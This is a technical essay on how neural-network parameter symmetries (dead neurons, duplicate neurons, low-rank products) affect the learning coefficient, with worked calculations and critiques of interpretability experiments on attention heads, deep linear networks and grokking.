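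For one input, Kurumadani finds that the bound at all-zero spare neurons equals a coefficient that Aoyagi had already calculated exactly. The smaller of the all-zero and duplicate bounds also matches the exact minimum for tanh networks. With one output, the duplicate bound is smaller for up to eight spare neurons, the two bounds are equal at nine, and the all-zero bound is smaller beyond that.

The amount that spare neurons add depends on which derivatives of the activation function are nonzero at zero. For swish, these have orders 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Two spare swish neurons with all weights zero add 3/4, because the first-order derivative counts in full and the second-order derivative counts by half. Two tanh neurons add only 2/3, because their second nonzero derivative has order 3 and counts by a third. The bounds require certain functions of the input to be linearly independent. Kurumadani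 gives conditions that guarantee this for continuous inputs, but notes that discrete inputs and symmetric arrangements of weights need separate treatment.

### Low-rank products

Consider a linear network with two 10 × 10 matrices, W₁ and W₂, whose target is a matrix of rank r. It has 200 weights and a change-of-basis group of 100 dimensions, so the ceiling is 50. Aoyagi and Watanabe found the smallest coefficient among the solutions of such networks in 2005, and *From Global to Local* restates Aoyagi's later extension to any number of layers. For two 10 × 10 matrices, the formula reduces to

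λ = r·(20 − r)/2 + 3·(10 − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if 10 − r is odd.

| Rank of the target | Calculation | Smallest λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 + 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 37.5 + 9.375 + 0.125 | 47 |
| 0 | 0 + 37.5 | 37.5 |

Halving the rank lowers the smallest coefficient by only 3, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 9.5.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, prove that the smallest coefficient of a deep linear network is half the codimension of its set of solutions, where the codimension is the number of weights minus the set's dimension. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the solutions for the duplicate tanh neurons form a curve in four dimensions, so half the codimension is 3/2, but λ is 5/4.

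To apply the result to the zero target, one counts the ways in which W₂W₁ can be zero. Let W₁ have rank s. Matrices of that rank form a set of dimension 20s − s², and W₂ must send every output of W₁ to zero, which leaves it 10·(10 − s) dimensions. Subtracting both from 200 gives a codimension of

100 − 10s + s².

The codimension is smallest at s = 5, where it is 75, and half of that is 37.5. At s = 0 and s = 10, it is 100.

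The set of solutions is thus a union of eleven pieces, one for each s from 0 to 10, and the pieces meet at some weight settings. According to *From Global to Local*, the coefficient at a solution is half the smallest codimension among the pieces that contain it. Rank can fall but not rise in a limit, so the piece for a given s contains every solution in which W₁ has rank at most s and W₂ has rank at most 10 − s.

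| Weights with W₂W₁ = 0 | Pieces that contain them | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix invertible, the other zero | s = 10 or s = 0 | 50 |
| W₁ of rank 8, W₂ zero | s = 8, 9 and 10 | 42 |
| Both matrices of rank 5 | s = 5 | 37.5 |
| Both matrices zero | all eleven | 37.5 |

All these networks output zero on every input, but their coefficients range from 37.5 to 50. When one matrix is invertible, the coefficient reaches its ceiling of 50, as it does for a full-rank target, so λ alone doesn't show that the network outputs zero. By this measure, two zero matrices are no more degenerate than two rank-5 matrices, even though the Jacobian has rank 0 in the first case and 75 in the second.

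Kurumadani's bound gives 50 for two zero matrices, above the exact 37.5. The bound comes from nearby weights at which certain derivatives have full rank, and it can be too high if the coefficient is lower elsewhere in the neighbourhood. An upper bound like this therefore can't establish that two networks with more than one input have the same λ.

Depth lowers the coefficient further if the target has low rank. For the zero target, the smallest coefficient is 50 with one 10 × 10 matrix, 37.5 with two, 33.5 with three and 27.5 with ten, after which more layers don't lower it. For a full-rank target it is 50 at any depth. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the order of the layer widths doesn't affect the coefficient for the zero target. A network with widths 10, 2, 10 has 40 weights, and one with widths 2, 10, 10 has 120, but the smallest coefficient is 9.5 for both.

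The query and key matrices of an attention head also form a product. Suppose that each matrix is 64 × 768, that there are no rotary embeddings, and that the loss rises quadratically in the entries of the product. If the product has rank 64, the pair has λ = (98,304 − 4,096)/2 = 47,104. If the query matrix is zero and the key matrix has full rank, λ is 24,576, and if both are zero, it is 24,064. The last two cases are equivalent because the product is zero in both, and λ differs between them by about 2%, compared with 25% for the square matrices. Most of the drop from 47,104 occurs because the pair is unused, as with an unused neuron.

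These results don't carry over to every low-rank matrix in a network. If ReLU neurons separate W₁ from W₂ and no two neurons share a crease, the crease argument shows that each used neuron contributes its full (p + m − 1)/2, whatever the rank of W₁. In the network with 10 inputs and 100 ReLU neurons, λ would still be 500 even if all the incoming weight vectors lay in a five-dimensional subspace. A low-rank layer lowers the coefficient only if the low rank lets the weights change in more ways without changing the network's function, as it does when a second linear map follows directly.

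### Rank drops without spare neurons

λ can also fall below the ceiling when no neuron is unused or duplicated. As mentioned earlier, this happens in polynomial networks at full weights where the Jacobian's rank r is below d, the number of weights minus the dimension of the generic symmetry group. Graziani also gives an explicit bound:

λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Dividing out the generic symmetries leaves d directions. The loss rises quadratically in r of them, where r is the rank, and each of these contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. In the other d − r directions, the function doesn't change to first order, so the loss rises at most as the fourth power once one corrects for the r quadratic directions. Each of these contributes at most 1/4, so the coefficient is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4. Each lost unit of rank lowers this bound by 1/4. With d = 8, the bound is 4 at full rank and 3.75 at rank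 7.

The theorem does not cover the duplicate tanh neurons, but the same reasoning applies to them. With d = 4 and r = 2, it gives an upper bound of 3/2 on the coefficient. The exact value is 5/4, because the loss rises as the fourth power in one of the two lost directions and is constant in the other.

Graziani contrasts rank drops with crossings, where separate branches of the set of computable functions meet. A model with one weight t that outputs (t², t³) has a rank drop at t = 0. If the target is (0, 0), the curve traced by the output as t varies has a cusp, or sharp point, at the target. Both derivatives vanish there, and the excess loss is t⁴ + t⁶, which gives λ = 1/4.

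Suppose the model instead outputs (t² − 1, t³ − t). This curve crosses itself at (0, 0), which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1. Near either weight, the output changes at a nonzero rate and the loss rises quadratically, so λ = 1/2, the same as at an ordinary point of the curve. The loss near one weight does not depend on the other branch, so crossings leave λ at d/2.

In *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, Graziani lists a third way for a function to be a singular point of the set without unused or duplicate neurons. The weights that produce nearby functions can grow without bound. This doesn't lower λ either, because λ depends only on weights within a bounded region. Of the three possibilities, only a rank drop affects λ.

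It isn't clear how often rank drops occur at full weights. Kohn and colleagues' theorem rules them out when the neurons' power is high enough, but it doesn't cover the squaring networks that Graziani studies. Graziani finds crossings in these networks and checks nineteen architectures in exact arithmetic, but the weights constructed in those examples all have full rank. The local coefficient there is d/2, the same as at typical weights.

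## How common are networks with more symmetry than their architecture gives them?

In every fully connected ReLU architecture with two or more hidden layers, some symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling hold across whole regions of weight space, and a random initialisation can land in those regions. People often state as fact that almost all ReLU networks have only permutation and rescaling symmetries, but this is false for these architectures. It would follow if every extra symmetry required exact zeros, duplicates or rank drops, because weights with those properties fill no volume.

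### What Phuong and Lampert proved

The usual source for the claim is Phuong and Lampert (2020), *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*. Their abstract states that, for architectures with non-increasing widths, permutation and scaling are "the only function-preserving weight transformations". The theorem is more limited. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer and no hidden layer wider than the layer before it, on inputs from a bounded open set. It shows that for each such architecture there is a network whose weights match, up to permutation and rescaling, those of every "general" network that computes the same function.

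A general network satisfies several non-degeneracy conditions. For example, products of its weight matrices have the highest possible rank, and no two neurons compute proportional linear functions. Almost all weight settings are general, which is where the phrase "almost all" comes from. The phrase describes the networks that might compute the same function as the constructed one, not how common networks like the constructed one are.

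A first-layer neuron makes a straight crease in the network's function, and a second-layer neuron makes one that bends where it crosses a first-layer crease. In the constructed network, every layer has at least one active neuron at every input, so no crease disappears from the output. The creases also cross often enough that one can tell which layer each came from. One can then recover the first layer's weights, treat the second layer as the new first layer, and repeat. If a network's creases rarely cross, its function may not determine which layer each crease came from.

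So the theorem supports the claim that some networks have no extra symmetry, but not that almost all have none. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves a stronger form of the first claim. For every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, there is an open set of weight settings with only permutation and rescaling symmetries, and the comparison is not restricted to general networks. This set has positive volume but may be a small part of the space of all weight settings. The Jacobian can therefore reach rank D − H, the highest that rescaling allows.

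Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick stated earlier, in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), that networks without extra symmetry have positive volume whenever no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Ramakrishnan found a counterexample to a lemma in their proof, in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026). The counterexample is a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that has the orientation-reversal symmetry described above. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem still proves the conclusion for the same architectures, except those with a single input. The reversal, like other discrete symmetries, leaves λ unchanged.

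Deng and colleagues prove that the only quasianalytic maps of the whole weight space that preserve every network's function are combinations of permutations and positive rescalings. Quasianalytic maps are a class of very smooth maps that includes every map given by power series. A symmetry that works only in one region of weight space doesn't contradict this result, because the same formula would change the functions of networks elsewhere.

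### Dead and always-active neurons

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b is dead if w·y + b is negative for every input y that reaches it. Neurons in the second hidden layer receive only outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so a neuron in that layer is dead if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without affecting the network's output. Small changes to the incoming weights and bias keep them negative, so this symmetry holds throughout a region of parameter space.

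Grigsby and colleagues state that regions with extra symmetry exist in every architecture with at least one hidden layer. If inputs can come from anywhere in space, the minimum should be two hidden layers, because every first-layer neuron with nonzero incoming weights is then active for some inputs. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) report in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that earlier work showed that typical networks with one hidden layer have only permutation and rescaling symmetries.

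This changes when inputs are bounded, as Phuong and Lampert's theorem assumes. Suppose the inputs lie in a disc of radius 1, and a neuron's two incoming weights and bias come from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The neuron's crease misses the disc if |b| is greater than the length of w, which has probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. Such a neuron is equally likely to be dead or always active. In a network with ten neurons drawn this way, the chance that all ten creases cross the disc is (1/√2)^10 = 1/32, so about 97% of these networks have extra symmetry. Smaller biases would lower this figure.

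A dead neuron adds nothing to λ, because no small change to any of its weights affects the loss. In a network whose layers all have width 5, a neuron in a middle layer has six incoming weights, counting the bias, and five outgoing weights. By the earlier formulas, it adds 5 to λ in ordinary use and 2.5 if its outgoing weights are zero but it still switches on.

An always-active neuron has w·y + b above zero for every input, so it acts as a linear neuron. Its bias can change freely if the next layer's biases compensate. When a layer has r such neurons, a change of basis can also mix them, as in a linear network, provided all their total inputs stay positive. Together, these changes give r² directions beyond the r rescalings, if the matrices on either side of these neurons have rank r. With r = 10, the extra directions lower the upper bound on λ by 50.

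### Other symmetries that hold over regions

Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which extra symmetries arise, including dead neurons. Another occurs when two neurons in adjacent layers are never active on the same input. Changing the weight between them has no effect, because either the earlier neuron sends zero or the later neuron outputs zero regardless. This frees one direction and lowers λ by 1/2.

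A neuron can also have more incoming weights than it needs to distinguish the inputs it receives. Suppose a network has two inputs and five first-layer neurons, and a second-layer neuron switches on only within one region where the first layer is linear. The vectors that reach this neuron while it is on lie in a plane, where a linear function with a constant term is determined by three numbers. The neuron has six incoming weights, counting its bias, so they can change in three independent directions without changing its output, as long as small changes don't switch it on elsewhere. These changes rotate the surface in the five-dimensional space where the neuron switches on around its intersection with the plane.

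Finally, later neurons can erase structure that earlier layers have built. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 5) − 6).

Both sides equal ReLU(x − 1). The inner neuron's kink is at x = 0 on the left side and x = −5 on the right side, but the outer neuron is off at both places, so neither kink appears in the output. The inner kink can move anywhere to the left of x = 1 if the outer bias changes to compensate.

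Gegenfurtner and colleagues work out when this happens in networks with two hidden layers. One first-layer neuron must have positive weights into every second-layer neuron, while all the other weights into the second layer and all its biases are negative. Each second-layer neuron can then switch on only where that first-layer neuron is well above zero. These conditions restrict only signs, so they hold over a region of parameter space.

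A kink can also become movable because the straight pieces on either side of it line up. In a network with one hidden layer, this requires an outgoing weight to be exactly zero or neurons to cancel each other exactly, so it happens only at exceptional weights.

A network can have extra symmetry even when it has no unnecessary neurons. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings for which no smaller network of the same depth, with no layer wider than the original's, computes the same function. At these settings, the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function, in ways that rescaling doesn't explain.

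### How much of weight space has extra symmetry

For one family of architectures, Gegenfurtner and colleagues' theorem gives an exact answer. The networks have two hidden layers of widths h₁ and h₂, with h₁ at least two and no greater than the number of inputs, and the inputs can come from anywhere in space. Apart from a set of zero volume, a network has extra symmetry exactly when at least one of the following is true:

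- some second-layer neuron has all its incoming weights and its bias negative, so it is dead;
- some second-layer neuron has them all positive, so it is always active;
- the second layer hides a first-layer kink, as described above.

Every combination of signs takes up an equal share of a ball around the origin. A second-layer neuron has h₁ weights and a bias, so the chance that all h₁ + 1 signs agree is 2^(−h₁). The share of networks with only permutation and rescaling symmetries is therefore

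(1 − 2^(−h₁))^h₂ − h₁·2^(−h₂(h₁+1)),

where the second term accounts for hidden kinks and is negligible unless both layers are very narrow.

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Share without extra symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 2 neurons | 53% |
| 5 neurons | 5 neurons | 85% |
| 5 neurons | 100 neurons | 4% |
| 10 neurons | 10 neurons | 99% |
| 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 91% |

Widening the first layer makes a given second-layer neuron less likely to have all its signs equal, but widening the second layer adds neurons that could.

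No such formula is known for deeper networks, so Grigsby and colleagues measured their functional dimension. This is the rank of the Jacobian over a large enough set of inputs, which counts the independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this dimension varies across weight space. When a network fits its target exactly under squared error and the rank is constant nearby, λ is half the functional dimension on the data.

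For each architecture, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations and computed the rank on normally distributed inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible rank. For example, a network with five inputs, three hidden layers of width 5 and one output has 95 weights, and rescaling limits its rank to 80. The table shows how often the networks reached their highest possible rank when the input and all hidden layers had the same width.

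| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The share of networks without detectable extra symmetry falls steeply with depth. It rises with width only if the number of inputs rises too. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more neurons are dead and more structure disappears in later layers. By contrast, they suggest that the creases of two neurons are more likely to cross in higher dimensions, so fewer pairs are never active together. These explanations are tentative, and they don't explain why the measured ranks in several architectures cluster at values one layer width apart. A dead neuron would lower the rank by twice the width,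 and a pair that is never active together would lower it by one.

The percentages are lower bounds, because a finite set of inputs can miss a neuron that rarely switches on. The calculation also misses isolated copies, but these don't affect λ. A more serious limitation is that all the networks were untrained. Training could remove extra symmetries or create them, and the experiments don't show which happens more often.

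The clusters still matter for comparisons of λ. If each random network's target is its own function and the rank is constant nearby, two untrained networks of width 15 in neighbouring clusters differ in λ by 7.5.

### Which symmetries cancel in a comparison

Parameter-dependent symmetries therefore come in two classes with different effects on λ. Together with the generic symmetries, this makes three classes.

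| Where the symmetry holds | Example | Effect on λ | Does it cancel within one architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every weight setting | Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Lowers it by 1/2 per direction | Yes, unless orbits collapse |
| Over a region | Dead neuron | Lowers it by 1/2 per direction | Only if both networks have equally many extra directions |
| At exceptional weights | Duplicate neurons | Depends on how fast the loss rises | Only if the reductions happen to be equal |

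Only generic symmetries cancel automatically when comparing learning coefficients. The derivation of the offset also works for symmetries that hold over a region, since it needs the symmetry only near the minimum. But two checkpoints from the same training run can lie in different regions. If a neuron dies between them, λ falls by the neuron's whole contribution. In small networks like those above, one can count dead and always-active neurons by recording which neurons switch on across the data.

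### Near-degenerate weights at finite sample sizes

Training with random noise will almost never land exactly on an exceptional weight setting. Such settings still matter because, when data are limited, a network close to one can look the same as a network exactly on it. Phuong and Lampert raise a similar possibility when they discuss why real networks seem more redundant than they would expect from their theorem, which is that approximate equivalence may be much more common than exact equivalence.

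Suppose a spare ReLU neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight c, and is rescaled so that its output before multiplication by c has a mean square of 1. If the target function includes the neuron's small contribution, the network's weights are an exact minimum. As before, the neuron then adds 0.5 to λ if c is zero and 5 if c has any other value, however small.

Now let c = 0.01. Pointing the neuron in a completely different direction changes the network's output by about 0.01, which raises the average squared error by about c² = 0.0001. Over n samples, the total increase is about n·c². The posterior gives all directions nearly equal weight until this total reaches about 1, so the neuron looks unused until n is about 1/c², which is 10,000 samples for c = 0.01 and a million for c = 0.001.

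The sampling estimator needs more data than this, because it multiplies the loss by n/log n instead of n. For c = 0.01, n/log n reaches 10,000 at about 117,000 data points. With fewer data points, the estimate is closer to the value for an unused neuron, even if the sampler works perfectly.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a coefficient for this situation. Instead of letting the loss tolerance ε go to zero, they measure the exponent of the volume law at a chosen tolerance:

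λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

The paper's example has one weight w and loss c²w² + w⁴. The exact learning coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero c, because the quadratic term dominates close to zero. At larger tolerances ε, the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the change happens at around ε = c⁴, not c^(1/4) as the paper prints. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.33 at ε = 0.0002 and 0.495 at ε = 0.000001.

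For the spare neuron, the change from 0.5 to 5 happens at a tolerance of around c². This agrees with the sample count above, since n samples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n. Bushnaq and colleagues consider how to choose the tolerance an open problem. One suggestion they make is to base it on how much the loss varies between networks trained from different random seeds, so that differences too small to matter count as noise.

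Limited data also make the boundaries of regions hard to locate. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, no first-layer neuron with nonzero incoming weights is exactly dead, because some possible input activates it. But a neuron that switches on only beyond five standard deviations is active on about one input in 3.5 million. It will almost certainly look dead in a sample of 10,000, even though it contributes fully to the exact λ.

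A finite dataset can also create symmetries that the full distribution lacks. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, neurons that fire on the same data points are a source of degeneracy. If no data point falls between the boundaries where two neurons in the same layer start firing, the pair acts as a linear layer on the points where both fire and outputs zero on the rest. Small changes of basis can then mix the two neurons without changing any output on the dataset, which adds two directions of symmetry beyond rescaling. A new data point between the boundaries would remove this freedom.

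The exact λ doesn't depend on n, so repeating the estimate with more data can help separate exact from approximate degeneracy. If the estimate rises as n grows, some directions that looked flat have small curvature. Balancing the neurons first, as described earlier, rules out unbalanced rescaling as the cause. If the estimate stays constant, the remaining degeneracy may be exact, or the curvature may still be too small to detect at the largest n.

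## Which kind of symmetry can be mistaken for learned structure?

If λ falls between two checkpoints of one network and the estimates are sound, parameter-dependent symmetries can explain the drop, but generic symmetries can't unless their orbits have collapsed. Training may have found a simpler solution, but the same drop can come from a neuron that died by accident or from another encoding of the same function. Generic symmetries can be mistaken for learned structure only when the comparison is uneven because the architectures differ, some weights were frozen, or the sampler treated equivalent networks differently.

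### What researchers expect symmetries to reveal

In Filan's interview, Murfet sets aside the "boring" generic symmetries. He is interested in the different degeneracies of solutions in different regions of weight space, which he takes to reflect qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. On this view, a change in λ within one architecture is a sign that the network has changed how it solves its task. Murfet presents this as a hypothesis to test rather than a theorem about training.

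Lucius Bushnaq is more doubtful about what we can learn from symmetries. His post *PSA* discusses quantities that stay constant during training. In physics, every continuous symmetry has a conserved quantity, such as angular momentum for rotation, and something similar holds for gradient descent. Take a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight q. The loss depends only on the product wq, so its derivatives are g·q with respect to w and g·w with respect to q, where g is its derivative with respect to wq. With very small steps, w² and q² change at the same rate, so w² − q² stays constant. If w = 2 and q = 1 at the start, it stays at 3.

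Bushnaq argues that this number is almost useless for understanding how a network works, because it only identifies one of many weight settings that behave identically. He expects the same to be true of symmetries that belong to a particular solution.

His doubt doesn't conflict with Murfet's view. A conserved quantity gives a network's position along a flat direction, while λ depends on how many flat directions there are and how fast the loss rises in the others. When a neuron dies, λ falls whatever the value of w² − q². The conserved quantity does affect estimates of λ, however. A step of size η multiplies w² − q² by 1 − η²g², which is very close to 1 for small steps. Without weight decay, an unbalanced neuron can therefore stay unbalanced throughout training and distort the sampler's result.

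In replies to the post, one commenter lists dead neurons, always-active neurons and movable kinks as interesting symmetries, because they can appear and disappear during training. Another calls the ReLU symmetries "boring, spurious things" and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that facts that hold only for ReLU rarely help to interpret a network. This rule would exclude neurons that are exactly dead, but not duplicate neurons or low-rank products, which smooth networks also have. An experiment based on it would change the activation function and check whether the differences in λ remain.

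### Small networks with spare neurons

Murfet and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in 2020. Their networks had two inputs, five hidden neurons, one output and 21 weights. The target networks had three, four or five neurons, whose creases lay along the sides of a regular polygon. The researchers drew 1,000 samples and estimated λ for both ReLU and SiLU (also called swish), with SiLU's bend made so sharp that it nearly coincides with ReLU.

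Rescaling alone gives all three targets the same ceiling on λ, (21 − 5)/2 = 8. Spare neurons should make λ differ between targets. A spare neuron adds nothing to λ if its crease lies outside the square of inputs, so by the earlier crease argument the smallest coefficient for a target with k neurons is (3k + 1)/2.

| Neurons in the target | Ceiling from rescaling | Smallest exact λ (ReLU) | ReLU estimate | SiLU estimate |
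|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.526 ± 0.027 | 0.522 ± 0.026 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.540 ± 0.025 | 0.539 ± 0.021 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0.555 ± 0.002 | 0.556 ± 0.021 |

The estimates rise in the expected order for both activations, but only by about 0.03 from the first row to the last, while the exact coefficient rises by 3. Most of the standard deviations are larger than the increase from one row to the next. Murfet and colleagues noticed that the estimate for five neurons is more than ten times too small, and concluded that the loss does not behave quadratically near the solutions. But by the crease argument, the loss does rise quadratically there except along the five rescaling directions, so the error is probably in the estimates.

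So the experiment is weak evidence, even for the direction of the effect. The SiLU column adds little, because with such a sharp bend the two activations are almost the same function, and a thousand samples are too few to detect that SiLU lacks an exact rescaling symmetry.

The experiment also does not rule out extra symmetry, and could not have, because extra symmetry is the only thing that should make λ differ between these targets. Here, a "simpler" target is one that leaves more of the five neurons unused.

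### Learned rank in deep linear networks

In 2024, Furman and Lau tracked λ̂ as they trained deep linear networks on a task where they already knew what the networks were learning. The networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width. The target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

Training began from very small random weights, and networks trained this way learn roughly one direction at a time. The loss plateaus, then drops as the product of the weight matrices gains another large singular value, which measures how strongly a matrix acts along one direction. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop.

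A mid-training checkpoint isn't a minimum, so λ isn't defined there. Furman and Lau avoided this problem by replacing the training targets with the checkpoint's own outputs, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum of a new loss.

With this replacement, the exact coefficient is 25/2 = 12.5 at every checkpoint, including the first, regardless of what the network has learned. A product of random matrices almost certainly has full rank, however small its smallest singular values are. At full rank, small weight changes can move all 25 entries of the product independently, which gives the value 25/2.

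What does change is how much of the curvature a sampler can detect. If r singular values are large and the rest are close to zero, the loss rises noticeably in r(10 − r) directions and hardly at all in the others. A sampler that registers only the noticeable ones would give these values:

| Directions learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate λ̂ | 0 | 4.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
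| Exact λ | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

λ̂ thus rises as the network loses approximate symmetries, which here correspond to directions it has not yet learned. That correspondence depends on the small initial weights. If training had started from large random weights, all five directions would have contributed to λ̂ from the beginning, and λ̂ would probably have stayed near 12.5 while the network learned the same matrix.

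It is still correct to read the rise in λ̂ as learned structure in this experiment, because the training loss and the sum of the singular values show the same steps, as Furman and Lau point out. Without such independent evidence, a rise in λ̂ could equally mean that weights had grown from small initial values without yet representing anything useful.

### Attention heads in a language model

Researchers don't know in advance what a language model will learn, so independent evidence is harder to get. Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined coefficient of each of the 16 attention heads in a two-layer transformer trained on text. The heads have the same shape, so their generic offsets cancel when the heads are compared.

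Wang and colleagues also classified the heads by behaviour, separately from the coefficients. Two heads attend to the previous token and one to the current token. Two are induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The other eleven complete memorised token sequences, which they call multigrams. Clustering the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves over training produced groups that matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher final coefficients had generally memorised more sequences, while the induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower final coefficients.

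This is much better evidence for Murfet's view than the small ReLU networks provide, but it does not explain why the simpler heads have lower coefficients. One possibility is that their matrices have low rank, because matching brackets may require only a few directions in the space of token vectors. For the 64 × 768 query-key pair considered earlier, λ is 47,104 at rank 64 but can be as low as 35,712 at rank 32, about a quarter less.

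In that case, a parameter-dependent symmetry would explain why a simple head has a low coefficient, rather than being an alternative to the explanation that the head is simple. The low rank might not have been learned, though, because small initial weights or weight decay could keep a matrix close to low rank even if the head hasn't learned a simple rule.

Measuring the rank alongside the coefficient helps show whether low rank explains a fall in the coefficient. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) measures both for small transformers that sort lists. Its "circuit rank" is the sum of the ranks of the heads' query-key and value-output products. In its baseline model with two heads, the network first learns rapidly, then the heads copy overlapping parts of the vocabulary, and finally each head takes over its own contiguous ranges. If the coefficient fell at the last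 stage while the circuit rank stayed the same, low rank could not explain the fall.

Wang and colleagues rule out a different cause, that a head has dropped out of use. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can complete only simple multigrams. Midway through training, the coefficients of several first-layer heads began to fall. But ablating these heads, which means replacing their outputs with an average, continued to worsen the full model's predictions, so the heads were still in use.

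Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads stopped handling some simple sequences and began passing information to the second layer. To test this, they altered the signal from the first-layer heads into the bracket-matching head. The change began to impair nested-bracket completion at about the time they had predicted. A separate measure of how strongly second-layer heads read from first-layer ones rose over the same period. The evidence for a mechanism therefore came from interventions on the network, after the coefficient had helped the researchers decide where to look.

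The two induction heads show why the coefficient alone wouldn't have been enough. They ended training with almost identical coefficients on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher coefficient, and its curve peaked several thousand steps later. Ablations confirmed that this head matters more for patterns with punctuation and special characters, and that the two heads developed at different times.

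None of this counts the symmetries inside a working head. The paper's most direct attempt to count them is an estimate of the Hessian's rank for the whole model. At a minimum of the loss, half of that rank is a lower bound on λ, because each direction with nonzero curvature contributes 1/2 and the remaining directions can only add to the total. Estimating the rank requires deciding which curvatures to treat as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed cut-off of 500 (the largest curvature during training was about 5,000) and a cut-off of 7% of the largest curvature at each checkpoint. The two cut-offs gave conflicting rank estimates, and Wang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

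They trust the learning coefficient's ranking of heads but not its values, and they write that a falling coefficient at constant loss can mean either more degeneracy or less complexity.

### Grokking

Grokking seems a cleaner test because the network moves from memorising to generalising with no change in architecture. The networks in the experiment by Cullen and colleagues described earlier had 1,024 squaring neurons and added numbers modulo 53. The estimated coefficient, averaged over 100 random seeds, fell from its peak as accuracy on unseen sums improved.

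A neuron that dies by chance in one run could cause an isolated drop, but it would not lower the average over 100 runs. If neurons died systematically across runs, the average could still drop.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the two kinds of solution, and these do not predict the drop. For the generalising solution with K neurons and modulus p, the formula is

λ = K·(3p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and rescaling removes one direction, so this is the generic ceiling again. For K = 1,024 and p = 53, it is 80,896. For the memorising solution, the formula gives only a range: λ can lie anywhere between p(2p − 1)/2 ≈ 2,783 and pK/2 = 27,136. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that λ rises when the network groks.

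The mismatch arises because only the memorising formula freezes weights. It describes an early phase in which the first layer barely changes, so it holds that layer fixed and counts only the outgoing weights, a third of the total. In the generalising formula, all the weights can vary. Comparing the two formulas therefore mostly measures the effect of freezing two thirds of the network, so the case for a drop in λ depends on the sampling estimates.

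The generalising formula also can't be exact for this network. The network has 53² = 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, so its behaviour on all inputs consists of 148,877 numbers. The Jacobian's rank can't exceed 148,877, so half the rank is at most about 74,400, which is below the formula's 80,896. The formula counts some changes to the network's quadratic functions that don't affect its outputs for any pair of inputs.

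The estimated drop, if real, could have another cause, which Cullen and colleagues provide. When only a smaller number, K_eff, of the K neurons are distinct and nonzero, they replace K with K_eff in the formula, which lowers λ. Generalising could require fewer distinct neurons than memorising, in which case the drop reflects a simpler solution. Weight decay could also eliminate redundant neurons after the network has already found the general rule. Both would lower λ during or after the improvement in accuracy.

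Cullen and colleagues argue against large-scale redundancy. Networks of every width eventually generalised, yet the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to width, so they infer that a wide network isn't a small one with idle neurons attached. But idle neurons can also add to λ. With p = 53, a neuron in full use adds 79 under the formula, while one whose outgoing weights are zero and whose incoming weights match no other neuron's adds 53/2 = 26.5. Both kinds make λ grow linearly with width, so telling them apart would require checking the slope and intercept. A direct count of distinct, nonzero neurons at each checkpoint would be more convincing, but the main experiments track loss, accuracy and curvature instead.

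Earlier estimates for modular addition were also too imprecise to settle the matter. *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a hackathon project, produced estimates for networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons that were within a factor of two of the theoretical value for an idealised network. This was encouraging for the estimator at the time, but an error of a factor of two is as large as the difference in learning coefficient between a network that uses all its neurons and one in which half are dead.

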